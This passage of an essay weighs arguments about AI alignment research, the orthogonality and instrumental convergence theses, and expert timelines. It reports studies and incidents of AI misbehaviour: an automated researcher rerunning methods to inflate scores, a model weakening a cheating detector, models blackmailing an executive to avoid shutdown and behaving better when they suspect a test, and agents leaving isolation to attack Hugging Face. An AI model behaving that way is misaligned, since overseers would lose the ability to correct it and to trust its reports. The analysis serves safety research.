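By August 2026, AI systems were doing some of this research. Chen and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten alignment failures, such as deception, in small language models. Five copies worked on each failure. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and shared the result. They continued for up to 48 hours.

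The score is the proportion of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closes, or (new − old) ÷ (1 − old). If a model behaves honestly in 40 percent of cases and training raises this to 91 percent, the score is 85 percent. The system scored 85 percent on deception, where Anthropic reported that human researchers had scored 20 percent. The system improved on all ten failures, and its best methods also worked on larger models and on tests it had never seen.

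For comparison, 28 people with experience in safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated figure was the best of about 150 noisy results. The corrections may also have made the models worse at following instructions. All ten corrected models scored lower on this, although each drop was within the margin of error.

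The system, whose task was to make other AI systems safer, also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, it reran the same method to get a better score by chance. This was reward hacking, the problem discussed in 2016, though none of the methods the study reported came from cheating.

These results help the case for waiting. The automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human, so postponed research may become much cheaper. But it relied on earlier human research and on tests that people had designed. Nearly all its methods for sycophancy followed an approach published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues took away the survey of earlier research, the share of the gap it closed fell from 29 to 21 percent, though they tried this only once. If everyone had waited for automated researchers, those researchers would have had far less to build on.

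The harder problems are still unsolved. Chen and colleagues warn that an automated researcher cannot improve a score for a failure that nobody has learned to measure, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. A system that cheated more persistently might also manipulate the tests. Anthropic encountered the first problem in practice. According to its assessment of its security incidents, its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misalignment, and finding a model's most worrying behaviour in advance remained challenging.

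### Which early work aged well

The early technical work that lasted was general enough to still apply after AI designs changed, and researchers could also test it on the machines of its day. MIRI's mathematics assumed the least about the machine, but it has had little visible effect on how developers train AI. Preference learning assumed slightly more, that the machine learns from rewards, but researchers could try it on a real program, watch it fail at *Pong* and correct it.

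Describing the problems was useful even without solutions, since developers still train against reward hacking ten years after Amodei and colleagues listed it. Efforts to attract researchers probably had lasting value too, as Ord predicted in 2014, though nobody knows how many would have joined the field anyway. Ord expected specific technical research to be worth much less if done early. He was right about MIRI's 2017 programme but not about preference learning, and few people could have predicted which would succeed. This uncertainty is a reason to fund several small projects rather than one large one, and the whole field cost little enough in 2015 to make that affordable.

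## The claim that advanced machines would value humans

As a fallback, some sceptics argue that advanced machines would treat people well whenever they arrived. If so, neither the date nor any preparation would matter much.

Sotala and Yampolskiy grouped mild forms of the claim under the heading "Little risk, no action needed". Bryson argued that AGI would bring ethical and social dangers no worse than those of other technologies. Whitby observed that the most intelligent people have not tended to gain the most authority, and thought AGIs would have no particular motive to act against humans. Jenkins agreed that a machine would act against humans only if someone programmed it to value itself above them, but she still considered AGI a real concern. Whitby's observation is fair about people, whose abilities differ fairly little, but it is less reassuring about larger differences in intelligence,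 since chimpanzees have no authority over humans.

In his entry "Superintelligence is Benevolence", Yampolskiy addresses a stronger claim. He cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued that people became less violent as their societies advanced, and Mark Waser, who expected wisdom to bring benevolence in machines too. He counters with a paper by Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman and with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His citations for the thesis include a paper he co-wrote about how an AGI might violate it. The entry is only three sentences long, and the subject needs more because people reach the same reassuring conclusion for different reasons.

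### Greater intelligence and better morals

People who hope that advanced machines would value humans can point to history. Most societies once accepted slavery and public torture, and most now condemn them. Part of the change came from argument, because it is hard to explain why only one's own pain should matter. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes the underlying belief that people discover moral truths by reflection, much as they discover mathematical truths. If that is right, a machine that reasoned far better than we do might be far ahead of us morally.

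But the people in this history already cared about somebody, and argument persuaded them to care about more people. A machine that cared about nobody would have no concern for argument to extend. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that people often understand one another's values and still reject them. They cite research suggesting that therapy for psychopaths may backfire, because better social skills make them better manipulators. They note that another researcher is more optimistic.

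Other writers base the claim on the benefits of cooperation. Waser thought that sufficiently intelligent minds would become altruistic for game-theoretic reasons. Hall listed traits, such as long planning horizons and guaranteed honesty, that should help machines survive competition with one another and make them more moral. Kornai used the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that any rational agent is logically bound to respect others' rights to freedom and well-being. He expected machines that ignored this principle to lose out to machines that followed it.

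Suppose a machine can gain 5 units by cheating a partner once, and the partner responds by withholding cooperation worth 2 units a round for ten rounds. The machine then loses 20 units by cheating, so even a selfish machine has reason to cooperate. If the partner is so weak that its cooperation is worth only 0.1 units a round, the machine loses only 1 unit and comes out 4 units ahead. This argument for cooperation works between equals, but the worry is about machines far more powerful than people.

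Sotala and Yampolskiy make this objection, and add that the best strategy is to look cooperative and cheat when nobody can retaliate. They cite experiments in which people who felt powerful thought less of those with less power and were less distressed by others' suffering. Trade would not necessarily protect us either. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because once engines could do the work, many horses were worth less to employers than their feed cost. Even so, Sotala and Yampolskiy note that the writers who hoped to make machines moral through competition did take AI risk seriously. Hall wanted designers to identify the right traits, which would require research.

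Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, asked whether a machine might treat people well because doing so benefits it, acquire a lasting disposition to kindness, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that intelligence alone is not enough to bring about any of these. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports Fox's explanation that kindness benefits a machine only while others can monitor, reward and punish it, which people may be unable to do to a superintelligence.

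### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the general point behind these replies into a thesis. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. His argument can be set out in three premises:

1. The intelligence that makes a machine powerful is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.
2. That skill can serve any end. The same talent for logistics can deliver food aid or plan a robbery.
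3. Learning more, even about morality, need not give an agent a new goal that overrides the ones it has.

Therefore, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

Critics mostly dispute premise 3. Bostrom supports it with David Hume's view that a belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but the premise could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh any motive that came from its beliefs. It might also be highly intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would produce such a motive, or so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires.

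He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to distinguish intelligence from a richer sense of rationality. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never minds what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. But the man could still be an excellent planner, and if he were powerful, other people would have to deal with his plans.

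The main objection comes from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, people and AI have a decent chance of coming to agree on them. A machine that was a genuine moral agent would then adopt the correct values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

Relying on this claim for safety assumes that moral facts exist, that the machine will discover them, that they will move it to act, and that they favour keeping people alive and free. If each assumption is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The machine might be safe for some other reason, but a 41 percent chance is a poor reason to skip the research.

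Philosophers question each step. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* holds that the arguments for moral realism are not decisive enough to stake humanity's future on. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that realists disagree radically about what the moral facts are, so a machine would still have to estimate them, and realism gives it no method for doing so. Bostrom replies to the third step that a machine could plan superbly but lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp moral facts fully.

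Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, considers a superintelligence that can take every creature's point of view. He argues that it would have no more reason to favour humans than to favour "Aryans", and doubts that it would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to go on as we are. Factory farming illustrates his concern. A morally perfect machine might improve the lives of farmed animals and still take control away from people.

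The thesis is modest, because it concerns which minds are possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe, both as impractical theoretical designs and as real machines. This refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness, but it does not show that an unkind machine is likely. Bostrom went further, saying that a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That was plausible in 2012, when people imagined programmers writing the goal by hand. It is less plausible for systems that learn from human writing, which is full of human values.

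### Interesting to a curious machine

Elon Musk and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber have both suggested that machines would find us interesting. In 2023, the year he launched his AI company xAI, Musk said he wanted to build an AI that tried to understand the universe. He thought it would be unlikely to wipe people out because they are an interesting part of the universe. He compared this to our attitude to chimpanzees, which we could exterminate but try to protect.

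Schmidhuber has worked since about 1990 on programs that reward themselves for learning. One way to do this is to make the reward equal to the improvement in the program's predictions:

reward = (error before learning) − (error after learning)

Suppose a program wrongly predicts 40 percent of what a person does next, and earns 10 points when further study brings this down to 30 percent. If the remaining 30 percent is pure chance, more study earns nothing, so the program has reason to turn to something else. Schmidhuber accepted this consequence, and expected curious machines to be fascinated by life, and by their own origins in human civilisation, for as long as they did not fully understand them.

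In a 2017 interview with the Guardian, he put more weight on machines' lack of interest in us, saying they would pay about as much attention to people as we do to ants. This is not very reassuring, because builders will put a road through an ants' nest even though they don't hate ants.

Being interested in something also doesn't guarantee protecting it. In 1844 hunters killed the last known breeding pair of great auks, large flightless seabirds, on an island off Iceland because collectors wanted specimens, which had become more valuable as the bird became rarer. After doctors eradicated smallpox, two laboratories stored samples of the virus for research. A machine might likewise satisfy its curiosity about humans with a few thousand people in captivity, detailed recordings of the rest, or unethical experiments.

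*Godseed* (2014) considers a machine that wants only to gain wisdom, and imagines it building particle accelerators out of black holes. The paper concludes that curiosity has little to do with benevolence, because the goal of extracting more information is "rather ruthless". Musk's own example supports this conclusion. People who protect chimpanzees mostly do so because they care about them, and chimpanzees are still endangered, partly because other people want their forests.

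### No motive to do harm

Pinker's argument about AI differs from the one Yampolskiy attributes to him. In a 2015 essay for Edge, Pinker wrote that people who fear AI are projecting the psychology of a domineering male onto intelligence. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and it does not supply the goal itself. People crave power because evolution shaped them through competition, he argued, but a machine designed by engineers has no such history.

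Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, made a similar argument in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He saw no reason to build a desire for resources or influence into AI. He also ridiculed the idea that a robot sent to fetch coffee would destroy everything in its way, because that would require engineers brilliant enough to build the robot but too careless to add any obvious safeguards.

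Pinker's view is very close to the orthogonality thesis. He and Bostrom agree that intelligence does not come with goals attached, so a machine need not want to dominate anyone. They disagree about what a machine would do for the sake of whatever goal it does have. Bostrom's argument here, the instrumental convergence thesis, has two premises:

1. Some intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
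2. A sufficiently intelligent agent will usually recognise this and act on it.

Therefore, many intelligent agents will pursue those intermediate goals, even if nobody gave them a drive for survival or power.

Bostrom discusses five such goals, and allows exceptions to them that summaries of his argument often leave out.

| Intermediate goal | Why it helps | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing to exist | The agent can go on working towards its final goal | A copy with the same goal may do just as well |
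| Keeping its final goals unchanged | A future self with other goals would stop pursuing the present ones | Changing them might win the trust of others who can inspect them |
| Thinking better | Better decisions bring more success | An agent with reliable expert advice may not need to |
| Better technology | The same materials produce more | Development may cost more than it is worth |
| More resources | Almost any project can use energy and matter | Collecting them may be too expensive, or strong rivals may already hold them |

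The first premise is hard to deny, but getting from it to catastrophe is difficult. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that most people sometimes pursue money and other kinds of power, but far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Showing that power is useful does not show that an agent would seek that much of it at such a cost to others, and this stronger claim needs a separate, equally strong argument.

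Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reached a similar view with a formal model. He found "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thought it might predict little, because you often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether a million dollars or the password to a telescope is more useful depends on whether you want to buy a house or find a comet. He thought the claim was more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

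Most people do not try to rule the world because they would fail, others would punish them for trying, and they would feel guilty. A weak machine also faces the first two obstacles. A superintelligence might face neither, in which case only something like a conscience would restrain it. Pinker and LeCun are therefore probably right about a coffee robot, but their argument is weaker for more powerful machines. LeCun's safeguards have the same limitation, since engineers can only add obvious safeguards against dangers that are obvious to them.

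### Systems that learn from people

The blogger Alexander Kruel further objected that developers keep the systems that best understand what people mean and do it, and that customers reject the others. He concluded that we can learn little about the minds companies will sell from a list of all the horrible minds that could exist. Yampolskiy, who lists this objection under the heading "An AI is not Pulled at Random from the Mind Design Space", answers that a product can be better than its rivals without being good, and gives most software as an example. Kruel is right that a possible mind is not necessarily a likely one, but developers and customers can select only for behaviour they see. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that training a machine to behave well in tests does not guarantee that it will behave well elsewhere.

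Language models have made Kruel's argument stronger than it was in 2013. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them, because they learn facts and values together from the same human texts. To satisfy users, their answers have to be both correct and acceptable. Ray Kurzweil had hoped for something similar. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he advised people to foster good values in society so that machines would reflect them.

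There is good evidence that current AI systems usually behave well. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic analysed about 308,000 conversations with Claude that involved subjective judgement, drawn from 700,000 anonymised conversations in one week. They found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's replies, and the most common were practical ones such as helpfulness and professionalism. Claude resisted the user's values in about 3 percent of these conversations, mostly when someone wanted something unethical. In rare cases it expressed values such as dominance, probably because users had tricked it into departing from its training. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic was studying its own product, used one of its own models for the analysis, and looked at chats rather than at agents with any real power.

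*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) asked models what they would do in dilemmas from science fiction. It concluded that their ethical understanding was good enough to challenge the orthogonality thesis, but its results seem largely consistent with the thesis. Answers matched human judgement 79.4 percent of the time. This rose to 95.8 percent with a written set of ethical rules, and fell to 23.3 percent with no rules and an instruction designed to make the model misbehave. A sentence or two changed the model's conduct from mostly good to mostly bad without making it any less intelligent.

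A model's choices may also imply values that nobody intended. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or another, and asked which they preferred. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the answers. Each outcome gets an average score *m* and a spread *s*, and the predicted chance that the model prefers A to B is

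Φ((*m*_A − *m*_B) ÷ √(*s*_A² + *s*_B²))

where Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives 84 percent. If a model's choices were random, no set of scores would predict them well. The team found that the scores fitted better as models became more capable. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

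GPT-4o was answering forced choices about imaginary people, so the result does not show that it wanted Americans to die. Its answers also may not predict what it would do with real people. But the result is a problem for the view that learning from human texts produces human values, because hardly anyone who wrote those texts would defend that exchange rate.

### How easily good values change

Some of the clearest evidence comes from an accidental finding, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. When they then asked it a selected set of questions on unrelated subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did this. In the version that *Nature* published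 in January 2026, the rate reached 50 percent for some models.

The team also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause hostility. The hostile model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people dangerous code, and to have applied it elsewhere.

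This counts against the idea that knowledge and good values are inseparable in language models, since a few thousand examples changed the model's values while it could still write code and argue fluently. It also counts against a simple reading of the orthogonality thesis, in which each goal can be adjusted separately, because the model's values changed together. That can also be helpful, since OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse the effect.

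The training in that study was artificial, but Anthropic found a similar effect in conditions closer to its normal work. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), its researchers gave a model information on how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the tool in 12 percent of cases. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, even though the model went on cheating. As with the computer security class, the wider effect depended more on what the behaviour implied than on the behaviour itself.

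In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues also tested how 16 models from several companies respond to the threat of being replaced. They put each model in charge of email at an imaginary firm. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI did so in most of theirs. Nobody had programmed the models to value their own survival, so LeCun's claim that machines will lack such drives unless someone builds them in looks too simple.

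But the scenario left the models few other options, and they may have been following a familiar kind of plot. In a version where Claude stated whether it thought the situation was real or a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was a test. If a model behaves better when it believes it is being tested, tests will make it look safer than it is.

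### An attack without malice

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

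METR inferred the agents' motive from records of what they did and wrote, so its finding is tentative. If it is right, the agents had nothing against Hugging Face. They wanted to know how someone would judge their work, and the company's computers were in the way. Their curiosity didn't protect anyone. Russell had this kind of harm in mind when he told Brooks that malice was unnecessary. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) suggests that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent to people a machine may be.

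Newer models have not clearly behaved better. In September the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the increase may reflect skill, because a weaker model might attempt the same attack and fail. But if greater intelligence reliably made models more moral, the more capable model should have been more likely to leave other people's systems alone.

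These cases refute the claim that capable machines will always respect people, since a single counterexample is enough. We cannot infer from them how often a superintelligence would do harm, because developers may train it differently, and some of today's failures come from confusion that a more capable system might not have.

Good behaviour is even harder to extrapolate to future machines. Bostrom pointed out that a machine might cooperate only while cooperation served its goals, and turn on people once it could do better without them. If a machine that cares about people and one that is only waiting for its chance would each pass a safety test 99 percent of the time, a pass is no evidence of which one was tested. Present models probably can't hide their intentions that well, so their good behaviour is reasonable evidence about them, but it is much weaker evidence about a machine that could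 work out what its testers wanted to see.

### Machines built to care

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, does not expect machines to care about people unless people make them care. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that intelligent machines would soon acquire the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control, which is the instrumental convergence thesis in brief. He doubted that people could keep such machines submissive. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts.

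The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, disagreed with this framing of the problem and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. LeCun was more sympathetic, and said that AI systems should have built-in objectives that act as guardrails, including submission to humans and empathy. This position differs considerably from the claim that machines will be harmless because nobody will give them harmful drives, since it requires somebody to give them good ones.

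Li's worry is serious, because a good mother takes the scissors away and decides when it is bedtime, and most adults would not want a machine to treat them that way for the rest of their lives. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* warns that even a well-meaning superintelligence could be dangerous if it did not understand how much people value freedom and autonomy. Maternal care is also selective. A lioness cares for her cubs but kills zebras, so a machine's maternal instinct would have to be directed at humanity as a whole.

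Hinton admitted he did not know how to build such an instinct. Evolution took many millions of years to produce it in mammals, and it is still unreliable, since some mothers abandon or kill their young. Engineers may find a quicker way. Preference learning is a modest start, but rewarding a model for replies people like is not the same as making it care what happens to people.

His proposal is therefore a reason to do safety research, whereas the other versions of the claim are offered as reasons not to. Researchers would have to know how to instil a mother's concern for us before anyone built a powerful machine. On Bostrom's account, an agent has reason to prevent changes to its final goals, so a powerful machine that already had other goals would have reason to resist acquiring that concern.

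## Experts who shortened their estimates and experts who still expect decades

Hinton thinks this research is urgent because he no longer expects superintelligence to be decades away. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio both shortened their estimates sharply around 2023, but the same progress in AI did not alarm LeCun.

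### Two changes of mind

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, and that he no longer did. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, though he said he had little confidence in it.

He gave two main reasons in interviews that spring. Language models had about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but contained far more knowledge than any one person, so he suspected they had a better way of learning. Digital copies of a model can also share what they learn. If each of a thousand copies is trained on a different book, they can combine the changes to their connections, and every copy gains what was learned from all thousand books. People have to pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing.

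These are better reasons to think machines can overtake people than to expect it by a particular date. Digital copies could have shared their learning in 1990 too, but they had much less worth sharing. Hinton has also made a prediction that was much too early. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train them, partly because radiologists do much besides read scans.

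In September 2026 Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), he said that predictions for superintelligence had fallen from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now expected it in "only a few years". When asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year."

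That year is a deadline for starting work on safeguards, which themselves take time to develop, rather than a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Hinton said the work was urgent because AI had begun to design better AI. He also called the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face a "little Chernobyl".

Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* described two proposals before Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until there were safety rules. To comply with the Kill Switch Act, engineers would still have to build an off switch that works on a system with reasons to avoid being shut down.

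Bengio changed his mind around the same time. Before ChatGPT, most AI researchers did not expect anything so capable for decades. Bengio includes himself among them in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which people had thought was decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades.

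In his 2024 essay, Bengio answers people who expect AGI in centuries or never. He thinks many of them are talking about consciousness or "true intelligence", whereas the danger depends on a machine's abilities and goals. To people who expect AGI in many decades, he replies that nobody can rule out that current methods need just one more trick. He also points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years, if not decades, to set up, which extends the lead-time argument from technical research to politics.

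Bengio suggested that the missing trick might be to combine GPT-4's broad knowledge and fluent language with the planning ability of AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that could plan better than people within the game of Go. Later that year OpenAI released the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They were a step in that direction, although people still dispute how well such models plan.

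Bengio's best evidence is his own surprise. If people who helped invent a technology misjudge its progress by decades, they have good reason to distrust how they made their old estimates. Choosing a new estimate is harder, and Bengio accepts that progress could stall and AGI could still take decades. He and Hinton are also old colleagues who were reacting to the same few models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

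Bengio has since put his advice into practice. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation that is trying to design AI with no goals of its own. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may choose measures that don't work if they act on weak evidence but may be too late if they wait for strong evidence.

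### Why adoption might take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because people have to turn a new method into useful products and then reorganise their work around them. A better model would not refute this argument, since people would still have to take both steps.

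Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides, from a talk at the World Bank, follow language models through four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies build products with it | A code editor that uses AI |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | Individuals make simple apps |
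| Adaptation | People and organisations change how they work | Software tailored to each user |

Progress can be very fast at the first stage while little changes at the last. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had still done little for productivity. The large gains came when factory owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and gave workers more autonomy, rather than from simply installing motors.

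Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting something the doctor already knew. Hospitals that have dealt with such a mistake have good reason to adopt new tools slowly.

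Learning from the real world also takes time. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because crashes hurt people. In many other jobs, the necessary knowledge is not written down, so a company would have to let AI learn by doing the work, and its competitor might have to start from the beginning.

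Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distrust figures on how many people have tried AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on a given day.

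Electricity is an imperfect comparison, because factory owners had to buy motors and move walls, while AI reaches people through computers they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that instant availability has probably made adoption slightly faster. But they think it mostly makes adoption feel faster, since people have to decide whether to use each new feature as soon as they hear about it.

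They also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change the world, and people have always gained power by using better tools. They do not think AI would be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI. They predict, for example, that it will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

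The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are some evidence against the second prediction. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests that ask for donations, because people often give to charity willingly.

### Limiting what AI can do

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their account, more capable systems first acquire more power, and people then lose control of them. Researchers who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from gaining so much power.

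Their methods come mostly from ordinary engineering. A company can give a program only the access its task requires, keep records of what it does, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of supervision, and they expect the market to encourage it because badly controlled systems make expensive mistakes.

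Narayanan and Kapoor also think dangerous systems would fail early tests. If a robot robbed a shop because someone asked it to get paperclips as quickly as possible, people would not trust it with more responsible work. Early tests are a sensible way to filter out clumsy systems, but they are less reliable for a system that can recognise a test, as Claude Opus 4 sometimes could in the blackmail experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem for developers to work on throughout development and use, but that still requires someone to do the engineering.

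Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by pursuing the wrong goal, by far the most "speculative" of the risks they discuss. They use the word in an unusual sense, to mean that the real risk may be zero and that research could help to show whether it is. They compare misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the question. By contrast, no amount of observation now will reveal whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade.

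This is a reason for research, though a sceptic could easily misread it as a reason to ignore the danger. Astronomers learned that the asteroid YR4 was harmless only because they kept observing it. Narayanan and Kapoor call for more money for research on AI's risks, particularly on neglected questions such as how criminals actually use AI.

Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They recommend several measures that would help whether AI turns out to be normal or not:

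- rules that make developers disclose more and report serious incidents
- legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers
- early warning systems and more technical expertise in government
- better defences in the places where attacks happen, such as email filters and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes what it calls nonproliferation, which includes requiring licences to build powerful models and banning their release for anyone to download. It argues that the necessary knowledge has already spread too widely, and that relying on a few companies would create single points of failure. Computer worms spread quickly in the 2000s, for example, because so many machines ran Windows. The paper acknowledges that some of its own proposals, such as encouraging the release of open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control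 if one appeared.

Slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to change how it works. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asked whether AI was normal. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's unpredictable dangers might justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products.

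Kapoor and Narayanan would require a much better justification for such restrictions. They object to restricting people before any harm has occurred, to burdening companies for what criminals might do, and to bypassing the normal process of making law. They object less to voluntary tests before release, which could give defenders more time. They dispute which restrictions are justified, but want the research done in either case.

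### LeCun, Marcus and Karpathy

Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes LeCun calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system that learns mainly from text cannot learn enough about the physical world to predict what its actions will do. He left Meta after many years to start a company that develops "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world works from video and other observations.

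Of the sceptics discussed here, LeCun comes closest to saying that research on controlling superintelligence should wait. In 2024 he wrote that before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than us, we need a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared the effort to urgently trying to make transatlantic jet airliners safe in 1925. Littman made the same argument about airbags and cars, and it does not require AGI to be centuries away.

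However, preference learning is a counterexample to both comparisons, because it also worked on machines its designers had not foreseen. LeCun also has a safety proposal, which is to build guardrails into future systems. He therefore objects to working on control separately from a design, and wants researchers to build safety into the design as they develop it. He thinks a key idea is missing, but his own company is trying to find it, so he can hardly be confident that nobody will find it soon.

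Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models are too unreliable to count as generally intelligent. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* reported in September 2026 that he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Small errors compound in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task without an error only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 percent per step, it will succeed about 90 percent of the time. So a system can seem close to reliable and still fail at most long tasks, but a modest improvement can make it useful quite suddenly.

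Marcus does not conclude that safety can wait. An unreliable system can be dangerous because people trust it too much. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he told the US Senate that AI needed safety reviews before wide release, as drugs do.

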